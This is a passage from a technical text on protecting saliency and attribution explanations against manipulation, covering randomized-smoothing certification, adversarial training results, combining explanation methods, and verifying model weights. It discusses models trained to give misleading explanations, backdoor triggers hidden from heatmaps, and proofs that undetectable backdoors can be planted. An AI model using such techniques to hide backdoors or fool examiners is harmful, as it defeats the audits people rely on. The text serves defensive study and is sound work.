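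No single rule for how explanations should behave protects against every attacker. Requiring similar inputs to have similar explanations helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction without making the explanation look abnormal. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that requiring the explanation to change with the prediction would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both.

An explanation can also be provably stable and still fail to expose a backdoor. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within regions that have flat boundaries, so an examiner can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. For the four-feature model at (1, 1, 0, 0), that distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No smaller change to the input can alter the gradient, (1, 2, 0, 0), but that gradient gives the sticky note a score of zero.

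### Smoothing

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which smooths out small ripples like those in g. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, the average gradient of g stays between 0.989 and 1.011 instead of swinging between 0 and 2.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, turn this idea into a guarantee for individual pixels:

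1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the picture 100 times, and compute a heatmap for each copy.
2. In each heatmap, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that it would get the same mark in more than a share τ of all noisy copies. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

A pixel marked important in 99 of the 100 copies passes if τ is 0.75, while one marked important in 60 stays undecided. The guarantee covers every change to the picture with a total size (the square root of the summed squares) below

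R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The guarantee applies to the smoothed heatmap, not to the original one, and holds with 99.9% confidence.

That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one colour value to change by 0.10, or every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture to change by about 0.00026, which is a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. More noise gives a larger radius but makes both the model and its heatmaps less reliable.

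Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, certifying the heatmap pixels whose marks were guaranteed not to change if the picture changed slightly. When they computed the heatmaps at the input, they could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient or integrated gradients. LRP and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, did best overall. The gradient had a high share of certified pixels when computed at the last layer, but its heatmaps located objects no better than chance. Certification doesn't show that the marks are in the right place, and it offers no protection if someone has altered the model.

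### Training for stable explanations

Developers can also train a model to make its explanations more stable. In adversarial training, they attack the model during training and teach it to give the correct answer anyway. Noppel tested nine defences of this and similar kinds on Grad-CAM heatmaps of small colour photographs. The simulated attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In some tests, the attacker tried to make the heatmap show a square, which succeeded on essentially every picture when the model had no defence.

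Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, reduced the attack success rate to 0% when the attacker left the prediction unchanged. Three of the four methods that also trained on altered explanations largely failed in this case, despite taking about six times as long (589 to 612 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 91 to 96). Noppel concludes that, across the kinds of attack, the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit.

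Protecting the model with explanation-aware training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 5 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 0% to at least 25%, but attackers could still change many predictions even where they could no longer control the heatmap. Noppel tested only one dataset and one explanation method, and the results don't rule out a stronger attack.

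Noppel does not explain why ordinary adversarial training protects heatmaps so well. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) may partly explain this for gradients. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can move the score by about ε·Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ|. For the four-feature model at (1, 1, 1, 1), changing every feature by 0.01 can move the score by 0.01·(1 + 2 + 10 + 10), or 0.23. Adversarial training keeps this sum small, which leaves most entries of the gradient close to zero.

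However, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* finds that adversarial training can make explanations vary more relative to changes in the model's output. To counter this, the paper proposes blurring the network's feature maps during training. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and the instability of plain gradient explanations relative to the output (lower is better).

| Training | Accuracy: clothing | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Accuracy: ImageNette | Instability: clothing | Instability: CIFAR-10 | Instability: ImageNette |
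|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% | 11.03 | 2.33 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 13.12 | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 66.6% | 11.77 | 2.54 | 2.77 |

Blurring removed most of the added instability on two of the datasets but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNette, it also lowered accuracy by another four points. The researchers measured stability by adding random noise to the inputs, which is a milder test than having an attacker search for the worst possible change. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation and reduces the curvature of the model's function indirectly.

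Training for stability can also go wrong. Noppel points out that a model whose heatmap is the same for every picture would get a perfect stability score, and that earlier studies largely overlooked this. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a stable heatmap may highlight a misleading region, and adds a training goal that rewards highlighting the right features. Someone has to know which features are right, and an examiner who suspects the developer can't rely on the developer to choose them.

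### Combining several methods

An attacker who targets one explanation method may leave others unaffected. Baniecki and Biecek give an example in which someone altered a picture to change its guided backpropagation heatmap, but the average of heatmaps from several methods was more resistant. Suppose one manipulated heatmap gives a trigger a score of 0 and three unaffected heatmaps give it 0.8 on the same scale. The average is 0.6, which may still be high enough to draw attention to the trigger, and the median is 0.8.

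The defence weakens if the attacker expects it, and Noppel cites attacks on several explanation methods at once. Picking the methods at random afterwards would force an attacker to prepare for more of them. An examiner could also combine methods that work differently, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, since two gradient methods may share a weakness. None of this is guaranteed to work, and methods often disagree even without tampering, so a mismatch alone isn't evidence of it.

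### Computing explanations from verified weights

Examiners can protect themselves most directly against a dishonest provider by computing the explanations themselves. They can check the developer's signature on the weights, obtain the explanation software independently and choose the settings before seeing any results. This prevents the provider from substituting a model that looks better under examination or altering the software. The provider must hand over the weights, or at least let examiners work with them on site. Examiners must also confirm that the public service uses the same weights, for example with Cai's high-uncertainty queries.

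Verifying a model's weights doesn't help if the developer trained the model to mislead. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no in-depth study on detecting models altered to give misleading explanations. They expected existing backdoor-removal methods to work on models whose explanations change only when a trigger is present, but were unsure about other alterations. Noppel mentions a later defence that replaces the layers that rescale a network's activations.

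Cryptography also limits what an examiner can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs can detect. They also proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, a trainer can plant a backdoor in one simple type of model that no efficient test can detect even when the examiner has the weights and training data.

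For decisions where society is unwilling to give a model's owner this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues recommend models simple enough for people to understand directly. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.
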